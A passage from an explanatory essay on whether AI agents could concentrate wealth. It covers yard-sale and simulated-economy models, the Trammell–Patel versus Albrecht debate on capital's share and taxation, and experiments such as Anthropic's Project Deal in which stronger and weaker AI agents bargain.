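$$\frac{dc}{dt}=c\,\bigl[\zeta(1-c)-\tau\bigr]$$

While the share is small, it grows at a rate of about $\zeta-\tau$. With an advantage worth 4% a year and a tax of 2%, a group that starts with 1% of wealth takes about 195 years to reach a quarter. As with return gaps, a model can end in an oligarchy but take a few centuries to get there, which leaves time to intervene.

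Wealth concentration also depends on who can trade with whom. In *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025) let traders deal only with their neighbours in a random network. Wealth then condenses locally, into several rich traders instead of one. AI agents that can contact every seller in a country would bring real markets closer to the original model, in which anyone can trade with anyone. They would also give people more choice, which usually weakens a local rich trader, but the yard-sale model cannot represent this effect.

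### How far to trust it

The yard-sale model is useful as a warning about arithmetic but describes an economy poorly. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015), wealth changes hands because of pricing mistakes, since two people who swap things of equal value stay exactly as rich as before. The basic version has no production or consumption, so one person can gain only if another loses.

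Real trades usually leave both sides better off. Suppose Maria and Tom each also get $5 of surplus from every trade. Maria then has $125 or $85 after a trade, and her typical wealth rises by about 3% per trade instead of falling by 2%. A surplus of about $2 each would cancel the fall. An equal dollar gain raises the poorer party's wealth by a larger percentage, much as the equal payments from the tax do. The party with the better agent might capture most of the surplus, though, so how it is split still matters.

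The bigger problem is that few people bet a fifth of their wealth on getting a good price. If luck decides whether the household with $100,000 overpays or underpays by 2%, it stakes $200 a year. Its expected log wealth then falls by about 0.0002% a year, and at that rate it takes 10,000 years to lose the 2% that Maria loses in one trade. Always overpaying by 2% costs it 0.2% a year, a thousand times as much. At realistic stakes, a lasting disadvantage therefore matters far more than bad luck in shopping, though its effect is still small.

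High-speed trading doesn't save the argument that luck concentrates wealth either. Splitting one trade with a 20% stake into twenty trades with 1% stakes cuts the total expected fall in log wealth from 2% to 0.1%, because good and bad luck cancel. An edge, by contrast, earns the same on a given total value of trades however finely an agent divides them.

Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, review hundreds of variations. They point out that traders have no obvious reason to refuse a yard-sale bet, since its expected value is zero. In a rival model, the stake is a fraction of the loser's wealth, so a richer trader loses on average and would stop trading. But a trader who cares about long-run growth should refuse a coin flip for 20% of their wealth, and a sensible AI agent would too. To avoid condensation, the poorer party has to win with a probability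 of at least

$$p^*=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}{\ln\frac{1+f}{1-f}}$$

If each exchange stakes 20% of the poorer side's wealth, that side must win about 55% of the time to keep its wealth from shrinking in the long run. With a 1% stake, it must win 50.25% of the time, which it could achieve with a slightly better agent.

One extension that allows for debt fits the American wealth distribution very well. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because, as Greenberg and Gao say, a model can produce almost any distribution if it gives people suitable differences in traits such as thrift. They also object that most of these models attribute inequality to luck, that few include firms and wages, and that some studies compare simulated wealth with income data.

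### A simulated economy that settles down

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) includes much of what the yard-sale model leaves out. It simulates 2,000 households, along with firms, a government and the rest of the world, over 600 periods as machines take over most tasks. Households earn wages, save, and own shares in firms. Some earn persistently better returns than others, and under Wossnig's settings a household's advantage fades by half in about eight years.

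The main experiment on concentration varies the dispersion of returns, shown in the table as the standard deviation of households' yearly returns. A dispersion of 0.05 means about five percentage points, close to what researchers have measured among real households.

| Return dispersion | Wealth Gini coefficient | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 0.44 | about 12% | about 35% |
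| 0.05 | about 0.63 | about 24% | about 53% |
| 0.07 | about 0.75 | about 39% | about 68% |

In the simulation, two extra points of return dispersion raise the top 1%'s share of wealth from a quarter to nearly two-fifths. If AI agents made returns that much more unequal, and the differences lasted as long as they do in the simulation, wealth would become much more concentrated. In a sensitivity analysis with a wealth tax in place, return dispersion influenced the Gini coefficient more than any other parameter, followed by persistence.

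But inequality stops rising before one household owns everything, for two reasons. Wages let people who own little keep buying shares. And in each period 2% of households die and poorer newcomers replace them, which breaks up fortunes. Both work like the tax in the yard-sale model. The second is an optimistic assumption, since in reality rich people tend to leave their money to their children.

Wossnig also adds a company that owns the AI and charges the rest of the economy a licence fee worth about 13% of output, so its owners become rich without bargaining better than anyone else. The wealth Gini rises to about 0.60 if the owners live in the country, against 0.54 if they live abroad. Foreign owners reinvest the fee in the country's firms and end up with roughly 70% of its capital. However, Wossnig chose the size of the fee instead of estimating it, and the 70% depends on foreign owners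 having nothing else to spend the money on.

Wages do a lot to keep the economy in Wossnig's model stable. They persist because Wossnig assumes that machines and workers remain complements, meaning that more machines make each worker more valuable. The most heated recent argument about AI and inequality is over whether that will stay true.

### Does accumulation correct itself?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this probably wasn't true in the past but probably would be in a future with advanced AI.

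Their explanation of the past uses hammers and hands. When the rich buy more hammers, each new hammer is less useful, because there aren't enough hands to use it. Returns to hammer owners fall and wages rise. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which says how readily firms replace workers with equipment when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. If $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, a standard model gives

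$$\frac{\text{income of capital owners}}{\text{income of workers}}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. Suppose it is 35% and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.6, the capital share falls to about 25%. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, it rises to about 40%. Accumulation is therefore self-limiting when $\sigma$ is below 1 and self-reinforcing when it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that the capital share in rich countries has long stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be an odd coincidence if $\sigma$ were well above 1.

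AI and robots that can do all the work would end this correction. Capital could produce without workers, so returns would stay high however much capital people accumulated, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate it at well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, which would benefit much more from automation than houses would. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would stop rising at a very high level. But the rich would probably save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, so inequality could keep rising.

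One reason the essay gives for the gap in returns is unequal access to investments, rather than skill. Much of the growth in AI happens in private companies, where only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue, because outsiders struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. They concede that AI might make such companies easier to value, or small savings easier to pool.

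In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replied with an argument from supply and demand. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. For that to happen, either workers would have to become worthless at every task, with no comparative advantage left anywhere, or capital would have to keep growing forever relative to labour. Capital can grow that way only if the return on the next machine always covers depreciation plus the reward savers want for waiting.

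Diminishing returns make it hard for capital's share of income to keep rising. If land, energy or any other input eventually becomes scarce, the return on each additional machine falls and accumulation stops. Capital's share might then level off at 70% or 80%.

Obsolescence makes it even harder for capital to keep accumulating. The fast progress that lets machines replace workers also quickly reduces the value of existing machines. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must keep earning 33% a year indefinitely, no matter how much capital has already accumulated.

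The 33% figure seems too high for the whole economy because it describes cutting-edge chips, and factories and power stations last much longer. Wossnig uses annual depreciation of 18% for AI computing equipment, including its buildings, and 5% for robots. With the same 3% for savers, the hurdles would be 21% and 8%. The progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones a better buy, and Albrecht lists cheaper investment among the offsetting forces. None of this undermines his more general point that a rising capital share is much easier to believe in than one that reaches 100%.

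However, Albrecht treats inequality as the split between workers and capital owners, and says this is a big simplification. The split doesn't show which owners pull ahead. At a capital share of 70%, people could still save from wages, so Wossnig's stabilising force would weaken but not disappear. Differences in wealth would also matter about twice as much for income as they do at 35%. Trammell and Patel's most extreme conclusion requires full automation, but much less automation would still make gaps in returns more important than they are today.

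### If everyone has the same adviser

In the automated future that Trammell and Patel describe, people with the same budget get equally good AI investment advice. This removes the capability gap from step 1, but wealth still concentrates.

Suppose Maria and Tom start out equally rich, both use the best AI adviser, and earn 10% a year on their wealth. Maria reinvests half of her income and Tom reinvests 90% of his, so her wealth grows at 5% a year and his at 9%. After fifty years he is about six and a half times as rich as she is. Today a thrifty person with average skill may fall behind a brilliant investor or a well-paid surgeon. But if most income comes from capital and everybody invests equally well, the people who save the largest share of their income get richer fastest.

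Appetite for risk matters too. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk in order to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which fell by 2% per trade for Maria in the yard sale. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves the same fraction and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. More cautious investors' wealth grows too slowly, and more reckless investors eventually lose too much. An AI adviser can calculate the right amount to risk under the rule for anyone, but it can't make its client comfortable with that risk.

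Even if everyone can choose from the same AI models at the same prices, wealthier people can more easily afford better advice. If advice of a certain quality costs $10,000 a year, that is 10% of a $100,000 fortune and 0.1% of a $10 million one. The price of using AI could therefore bring back a small part of the capability gap.

### Proprietary and commodity AI

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, look at firms instead of savers. They ask why AI might increase inequality even though, in some experiments, it helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. They argue that when skill matters less, value moves to the things AI needs, such as data, computing power and good organisation, and that a few firms have most of these.

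Whether this happens depends on the kind of AI. In the model, a firm can produce the traditional way or with AI. If AI production relies more on the firm's own assets than traditional production does, as with proprietary systems that need huge data centres, better AI increases the advantage of firms that already have more assets. If AI becomes a commodity that anyone can use without large investments, better AI reduces that advantage. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the commodity case more likely.

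Chen and Meng also calculate whether the advantage would feed on itself. Let $\eta$ be the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more of these assets, and $\gamma$ the same for labour. Profits then rise by

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

percent. Above 1, large firms earn more per dollar of assets than small ones and keep pulling away. With the values Chen and Meng fitted to earlier studies, AI raises this number from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with twice the assets then earns about 64% more profit, so it earns less per dollar and grows more slowly in percentage terms. The gap between large and small firms widens, but it doesn't explode.

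They warn that it could pass 1 if assets become more important or if AI replaces workers. More important assets could have this effect, but $\eta$ would have to rise from 0.32 to above 0.45. The claim about replacing workers looks like a mistake, because if output depends less on labour, $\gamma$ falls, $1-\gamma$ rises, and the number moves further below 1.

The paper also reports that AI raises the overall Gini coefficient by 0.005, a tiny increase, but this isn't a finding because Chen and Meng used that figure as one of six targets to fit the model. They also say that other reasonable assumptions about how firms share profits with workers would make AI lower the coefficient instead. The useful result is that AI's effect on inequality depends on how widely good agents are available. Cheap, similar agents could have the opposite effect from a single good agent owned by one company, even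 if the agents can do the same things.

### Taxing capital

The yard-sale threshold suggests taxing wealth at least as fast as advantage builds it up. In the opening example, a 2% yearly tax on the wealth of the group earning 7% would cut its return to about 4.9%, slightly less than everyone else's. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital, and think that under full automation almost nothing else would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

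They acknowledge that in an economy that grows by accumulating capital, a tax that discourages saving slows growth permanently. Capital would also be easier to move than it is today, because robots could work anywhere and investors would only have to send new investment elsewhere. If all new investment went to a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as a high-tax one after around a decade with returns of 5%, or after a year with returns of 100%.

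Albrecht thinks workers would pay for such a tax through lower wages for as long as they still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. With a 20% tax on capital income, a machine has to earn 6.25% before tax for anyone to fund it. Machines earning between 5% and 6.25% never get built, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. A worldwide agreement stops capital from moving abroad, but people can still save less. Albrecht adds that the tension is built into Trammell and Patel's story, because the readiness to accumulate that makes capital grow explosively also lets it shrink when governments tax it.

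This objection is strong for a long transition in which most people live on wages. It is weaker if the government pays the revenue to workers, since they could be better off overall despite lower wages. It is also much weaker at Trammell and Patel's endpoint, where there are hardly any wages to protect.

Wossnig tested taxes in the simulation, allowing for avoidance and wealth moving abroad. A 1% wealth tax cut the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.19, and a 2% tax cut it to 0.15. Higher rates did not lower it further and mostly pushed wealth offshore. An income tax funding a universal basic income left the Gini at 0.58. The wealth tax effects are implausibly large for such low rates, and Wossnig calls them an upper bound. The simulated government takes shares at book value without affecting their price, and it ends up owning much of the economy, which is also a form of concentration.

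A wealth tax on residents can't reach an AI owner who lives abroad. In the simulated country, a 15% tax on robots lowered the foreign share of capital only from 69% to 64%. A 30% tax on the licence fee, with the revenue paid out to citizens, lowered the share to 40%, but tax treaties often cap such taxes well below 30%.

Other taxes would do less to discourage saving. The economist Basil Halperin replied to the essay that governments could still tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. It would spread income, but ownership of capital, and the power it brings, could still concentrate. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but they account for only about 5% of income, which limits what a tax on them can raise.

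Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending for the rich, and looser rules on how banks may invest small savers' deposits. The looser rules would narrow the gap in returns by letting small savers pool their money and buy into the same private companies as large investors. This would raise small savers' returns without giving anyone less reason to save. It would also put ordinary deposits into riskier investments, and the government would probably have to insure those deposits.

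## Experiments in which stronger and weaker AI agents bargain

Models of compounding assume that somebody already has an advantage. Researchers have tested whether a more capable agent gives its principal one (step 2) by having agents of different strength bargain with each other and comparing the prices. The stronger agent usually wins better terms. Where researchers have expressed the difference in money, it ranges from about 1% to 14% of the price, depending on what the agents are trading, which side has the stronger agent, and how weak the other agent is.

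### A week of haggling over used goods

In the best-known test, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and could post items, make offers and close deals on the chat service Slack without checking with the employee it represented.

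Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants completed a survey before learning how the runs differed and which run's deals they would carry out. In that run, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

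The table gives the main comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Comparison | Result for Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other (44 items) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
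| Price when Opus sells, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The last two estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs and compare prices for the same item. Relative to the mean price of $20.05, Opus earned sellers about 13% more and saved buyers about 12%. The margins of error are wide, though. The p-value of 0.030 for sellers means their true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 cents to $5.

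Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, the buyer's model made a difference of only $2.45. The rest of the $5.55 gap may arise because the two groups of buyers bought different things, or because weak buyers do especially badly against strong sellers.

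The main caveat, which Anthropic raises in a footnote, is that participants were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that took place weren't random. Opus agents may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities, such as a keener buyer, in which case the estimates overstate how well they haggled. The person an agent represented benefits equally from a better price either way. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

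### Whether people notice a worse agent

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.378). Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and thinks people in real markets might not either.

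This evidence is thinner than the evidence on prices. Of the 69 participants, 28 had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked both results. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone could easily produce this split (p = 0.345), but 28 people are too few to reliably reveal a moderate preference. If 61% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in six. A loss of two or three dollars on a used lamp is also hard to notice.

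Even so, people are likely to miss such losses, because they see the price their agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. Someone who can't tell that their agent is worse has little reason to switch, so the gap between agents (step 1) could last longer than a gap between products whose faults are obvious.

### Houses and cars

No real goods change hands in simulations, but researchers can run many more trades. Both early statements of the worry rely on the same simulation, from *The Automated but Risky Game* by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025). They collected 100 real products (electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate) and their retail prices. They had GPT-4o estimate each product's wholesale cost, which only the seller's agent saw. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no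 deal makes sense for both sides.

Nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. They bargained over 50 of the products at five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. In a separate test with six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the larger versions got better deals in both roles.

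To express the gap in money, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones. They used the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and compared each result with the result when DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides.

| Weak model | When it buys, its principal pays | When it sells, its principal receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
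| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers, which may be partly because two strong agents settled only 6.1% below the retail price on average. Compared with that settlement, a weak buyer could lose little unless it paid more than the retail price, whereas a weak seller could lower its price to the wholesale cost.

Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages are changes in the amount paid. The percentage loss of profit must be larger, because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. If a house costs its seller 80% of the retail price, selling it at GPT-3.5's average of 17% below retail would cut the profit from about 14% of the retail price to about 3%. The average payment in these cases was $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the figures, and they may not hold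 for cheaper goods such as headphones.

The weaker models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget 12% of the time and sold below cost 8% of the time, while most of the stronger models made each mistake less than 3% of the time. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early, and when the seller's agent raised its price to match, they paid more than the listed price without objecting.

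Agents with higher budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets, which goes against the idea that agents help the rich most. Agents with plenty to spend tended to accept the first price that fitted the budget. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an agent that can spend only the wholesale cost must either get a deep discount or walk away. But a wealthy principal would still benefit from not telling an agent how much money is available.

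### A larger total and a less equal split

A more capable agent could take more from the other side, or it could find deals that leave both sides better off. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games among over 30 models. In one type of game the agents divided a set of items, in another they bargained over a treaty, and in a third they decided together how to spend a shared budget. The researchers measured general capability using ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

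In these experiments, more capable agents raised the combined gains but also extracted more from weaker partners. Play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models.

The weaker side ends up better off only if the larger deal more than makes up for its smaller share. Suppose two mediocre agents find a deal worth $80 and split it evenly. If a better agent on one side raises the deal's value to $100, the other side gains as long as it keeps more than 40%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody loses.

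The kind of game also matters, though exactly how is unsettled. A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), reports the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating treaties. In the conference paper, treaty bargaining was more robust to capability gaps than the other two games. According to *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, more capability didn't always bring better results when competition was high. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, the advantage of capability sometimes grew because agents formed coalitions.

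In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) find that capability matters less to who wins. In the game, a supplier and a retailer negotiate the order size and total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Liang and Xu infer that agents' capability governs how much value they create, and that the company that made them more reliably predicts how that value is split. The companies' best models captured 98.9% of the available surplus on average, their middle models 96.4% and their oldest 91.0%. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

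Liang and Xu calculate that capability accounts for only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the worry that AI-mediated markets could concentrate capital and power, because the figure comes from negotiations in which both sides ran the same model. With no capability gap between the two sides, capability could hardly decide who won. The factors in the calculation, which didn't include the model's maker, also explained only about 15% of the total variation.

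A second problem is that the companies' best models may not be equally capable. When they played one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 57% of the surplus on average across both roles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 49% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 44%. Some of that difference could come from capability rather than the maker's style, but probably not all of it, because Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer and only 27% as a seller.

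Liang and Xu ran a cleaner test of capability by pairing two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows how one side's share of the surplus changes when it upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2.

| Side that upgrades | Against GPT-5-mini | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 58.1% to 64.8% | 47.7% to 62.1% |
| Buyer | 41.9% to 52.3% | 35.2% to 37.9% |

The upgrade is worth between 3 and 14 percentage points of the surplus in all four cases, and about 9 on average. Raising Maria's bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.6 in the desk sale was therefore a realistic example. At the game's costs and prices, 9 points of surplus is roughly 5% of what the retailer pays for the order. For a supplier with thin margins, that could be a large part of the year's profit.

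### What the stronger agent does differently

A stronger agent might get better deals by working out what the other side wants and using that knowledge. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use such knowledge to their advantage by telling them the other side's priorities. Two agents, both running on the model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement of who knew what.

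The agents understood the information about each other's priorities but gained little from it. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers' reasoning identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. Outcomes were scored from 0, the walk-away point, to 1, the ideal contract. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller scored 0.044 lower than with no information, and the buyer scored 0.069 higher. The seller's agent mostly used the information to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors or warranties, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave in on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

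Cosentino and colleagues also made each agent write down, before every offer, what it would give up and what it would request in return. The deals didn't become more efficient, and informed agents failed to reach a deal in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%.

The final price followed the first price named by either side much more closely than it followed how much the two sides cared about price. Since both sides always ran the same model, the experiment can't show whether a stronger agent would have made better use of the information. Opening offers also seem to matter in the other experiments. Opus asked $20 more than Haiku for the ruby. In Liang and Xu's game, Gemini-3-Pro, which did best against the other companies' models, claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer.

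There is some evidence that a bold opening is easy to teach. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters to act as a buyer, rewarding it for the share of the surplus it kept and penalizing it for offering more than its budget. Before training, the model tended to open close to its full budget. It first learned to open low, then went through a phase in which its low offers led to deadlock, and finally learned to persuade sellers while still closing deals. After training, it extracted more surplus than frontier models over ten times its size and also did well against stronger sellers that it hadn't met in training.

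Bargaining skill is therefore partly separate from general capability. In *SidConArena* (2026), a test in which several agents trade and invest in a shared economy, some recent and generally capable models can still do poorly. This could limit concentration, because a small company without a lead in general AI could still train a specialist that beats a giant model at bargaining. But it could also favor large companies, since a retailer with a million negotiations a year has the data to train a specialist and more reason to do so than a shopper who buys a car every eight years.

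The strongest influence on the split in Liang and Xu's game was a number in the instructions that told both agents how patient each side was. In the negotiations between OpenAI's two models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was the more patient side to about 67% when the buyer was. Rubinstein's theory predicts the direction, but the agents stayed closer to an even split than the theory does. When a model played itself, buyers got 40% where the benchmark gave them 13%, and 71% where it gave them 91%. A principal can change such a setting for free. (Other instructions may do less, since telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect in Project Deal.)

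Paying for more computing time seems to do little to improve an agent's bargaining results. Zhang and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer didn't reliably improve their results. Liang and Xu varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 and found that higher effort shortened the talks but left the split about the same. This weakens one version of step 4, in which a rich principal runs the same model as everyone else but spends more on each negotiation. It doesn't rule out a rich principal gaining an advantage by paying for a better model.

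### As both sides improve

Part of the stronger agent's advantage comes from the weaker agent's blunders, and that part seems to be disappearing. In Liang and Xu's game, the companies' oldest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the best ones. Nearly all of these contracts came from two models that don't reason step by step before they answer. The weak agents in the 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues didn't either, so the 14% loss probably no longer applies to anyone using a recent model.

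The other part comes from holding out for a better price, and it persists among agents that rarely blunder. GPT-5-mini, one of those middle models, still loses to GPT-5.2. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer and made $931 per contract, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini also faced a stronger buyer.

Tests with newer models show a similar spread. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. An agent that accepted every opening quote would have kept 50% of the bargaining range. The worst model, Kimi K2.6, kept 60% and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81%, so the best gained about three times as much from haggling as the worst. Almost all the talks ended in a deal, so failures to agree can't explain the difference. No model got suppliers all the way down to their costs, so even the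 best agents could improve.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. On 5 December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement left out which model did best.

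The largest gap may soon be between people who have an AI agent and people who bargain for themselves. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from a business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the course's students, who had a semester of negotiation training that most people lack.

The advantage seems to depend more on the gap between the two agents than on how good they both are, and there is no clear sign that it fades when the other side is strong. With OpenAI's two models, sellers gained more from upgrading when the buyer was strong, while buyers gained more from upgrading when the seller was weak. Zhang and colleagues' finding that extraction rises with capability also suggests that the advantage hasn't levelled off yet. An agent can't take more than the whole surplus, but in Liang and Xu's experiment the best models were still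 far from that limit when they faced each other.

A reasonable guess is that losses per trade will fall from the 14% of the worst old models to nearer 5%, and stay around there for as long as people use models of unequal strength. That guess combines results from very different games. A much better test would be to repeat one experiment with each new generation of models, including both the best and the cheapest.

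### Small stakes and single trades

Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less. In the run that counted, each person took part in about five trades as a buyer or seller, so an edge of $2.50 per trade would come to about $14 for the week. Trades this small are enough to show that an edge exists, but they are little evidence of how large it would be on a house. With $500,000 at stake, people read the contract, get other quotes and often hire a professional, any of which would limit the losses from a weak agent. The simulated houses were expensive, but nobody stood to lose money on them.

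The simulations also mostly leave out competing buyers and sellers, who narrow the range of prices that bargaining skill can affect. Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer a single seller, and Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero. Project Deal did have competing buyers, but items such as a used snowboard or a hand-painted jack-o'-lantern have few close substitutes. All three studies therefore measured bargaining skill in conditions where it should matter a lot.

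Repeated trade could help either side. A supplier who keeps losing might get a better agent or stop selling to that customer, while a winning agent might learn the lowest price the supplier will accept and push harder each time. Current agents don't seem very good at learning from earlier deals. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 16 of the 18 models paid more on repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier than they would have if the prices they had already negotiated had come up in random order.

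Having more money can also be an advantage in repeated dealings, whatever the agent's skill. In *SCARCE* (2026), AI agents working on software bid against one another over many rounds, and in some runs one agent had a larger budget. With the model GLM-5.3, the rich agent bid too much early on and ran short of money. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rich agent steadily bid more than the others. It won 84% of contested rounds at full budget and 53% when its budget was depleted, which rarely happened. A single trade can't reveal this advantage, which may matter more for concentration than a difference of a few dollars in the price of a bicycle.

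In Project Deal and the simulated sales, winners also couldn't spend their gains on better agents, so these experiments test only step 2 of the loop. An experiment could also test steps 3 and 4 if agents started each round with their winnings from the last one and their principals had to pay realistic prices for stronger models. It would probably need hundreds of rounds, because a 5% edge on a few trades is hard to tell from luck.

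## Experiments with whole markets of AI agents

Most of the bargaining experiments paired one buyer with one seller. In a market, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with, and all the agents trade under common rules. Some rules greatly limit how far a clever agent can take advantage of a weak one, while others widen the gap between agents.

### Random traders in an efficient auction

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market's success depends on its traders. They used a double auction, the format of many stock exchanges, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. The best bid and the best ask stand until somebody improves on them, and when the two meet, those traders make a deal. Gode and Sunder's "zero-intelligence" traders were programs that picked prices at random, except that a buyer couldn't bid more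 than the good was worth to it and a seller couldn't ask for less than its cost.

These traders captured nearly 99% of the possible surplus on average, about as much as business students did in the same markets. Without the restriction, traders captured less than 50% in one of the five markets.

The earlier market for desks helps explain why random prices work so well. Four sellers would accept $40, $60, $80 and $100, and four buyers would pay up to the same amounts. The most they can gain together is $80, when the two sellers who would accept the least sell to the two buyers who would pay the most. A buyer who can bid anything up to $100 will usually outbid one who has to stop at $40, so the buyers and sellers with the most to gain tend to trade without anyone planning it.

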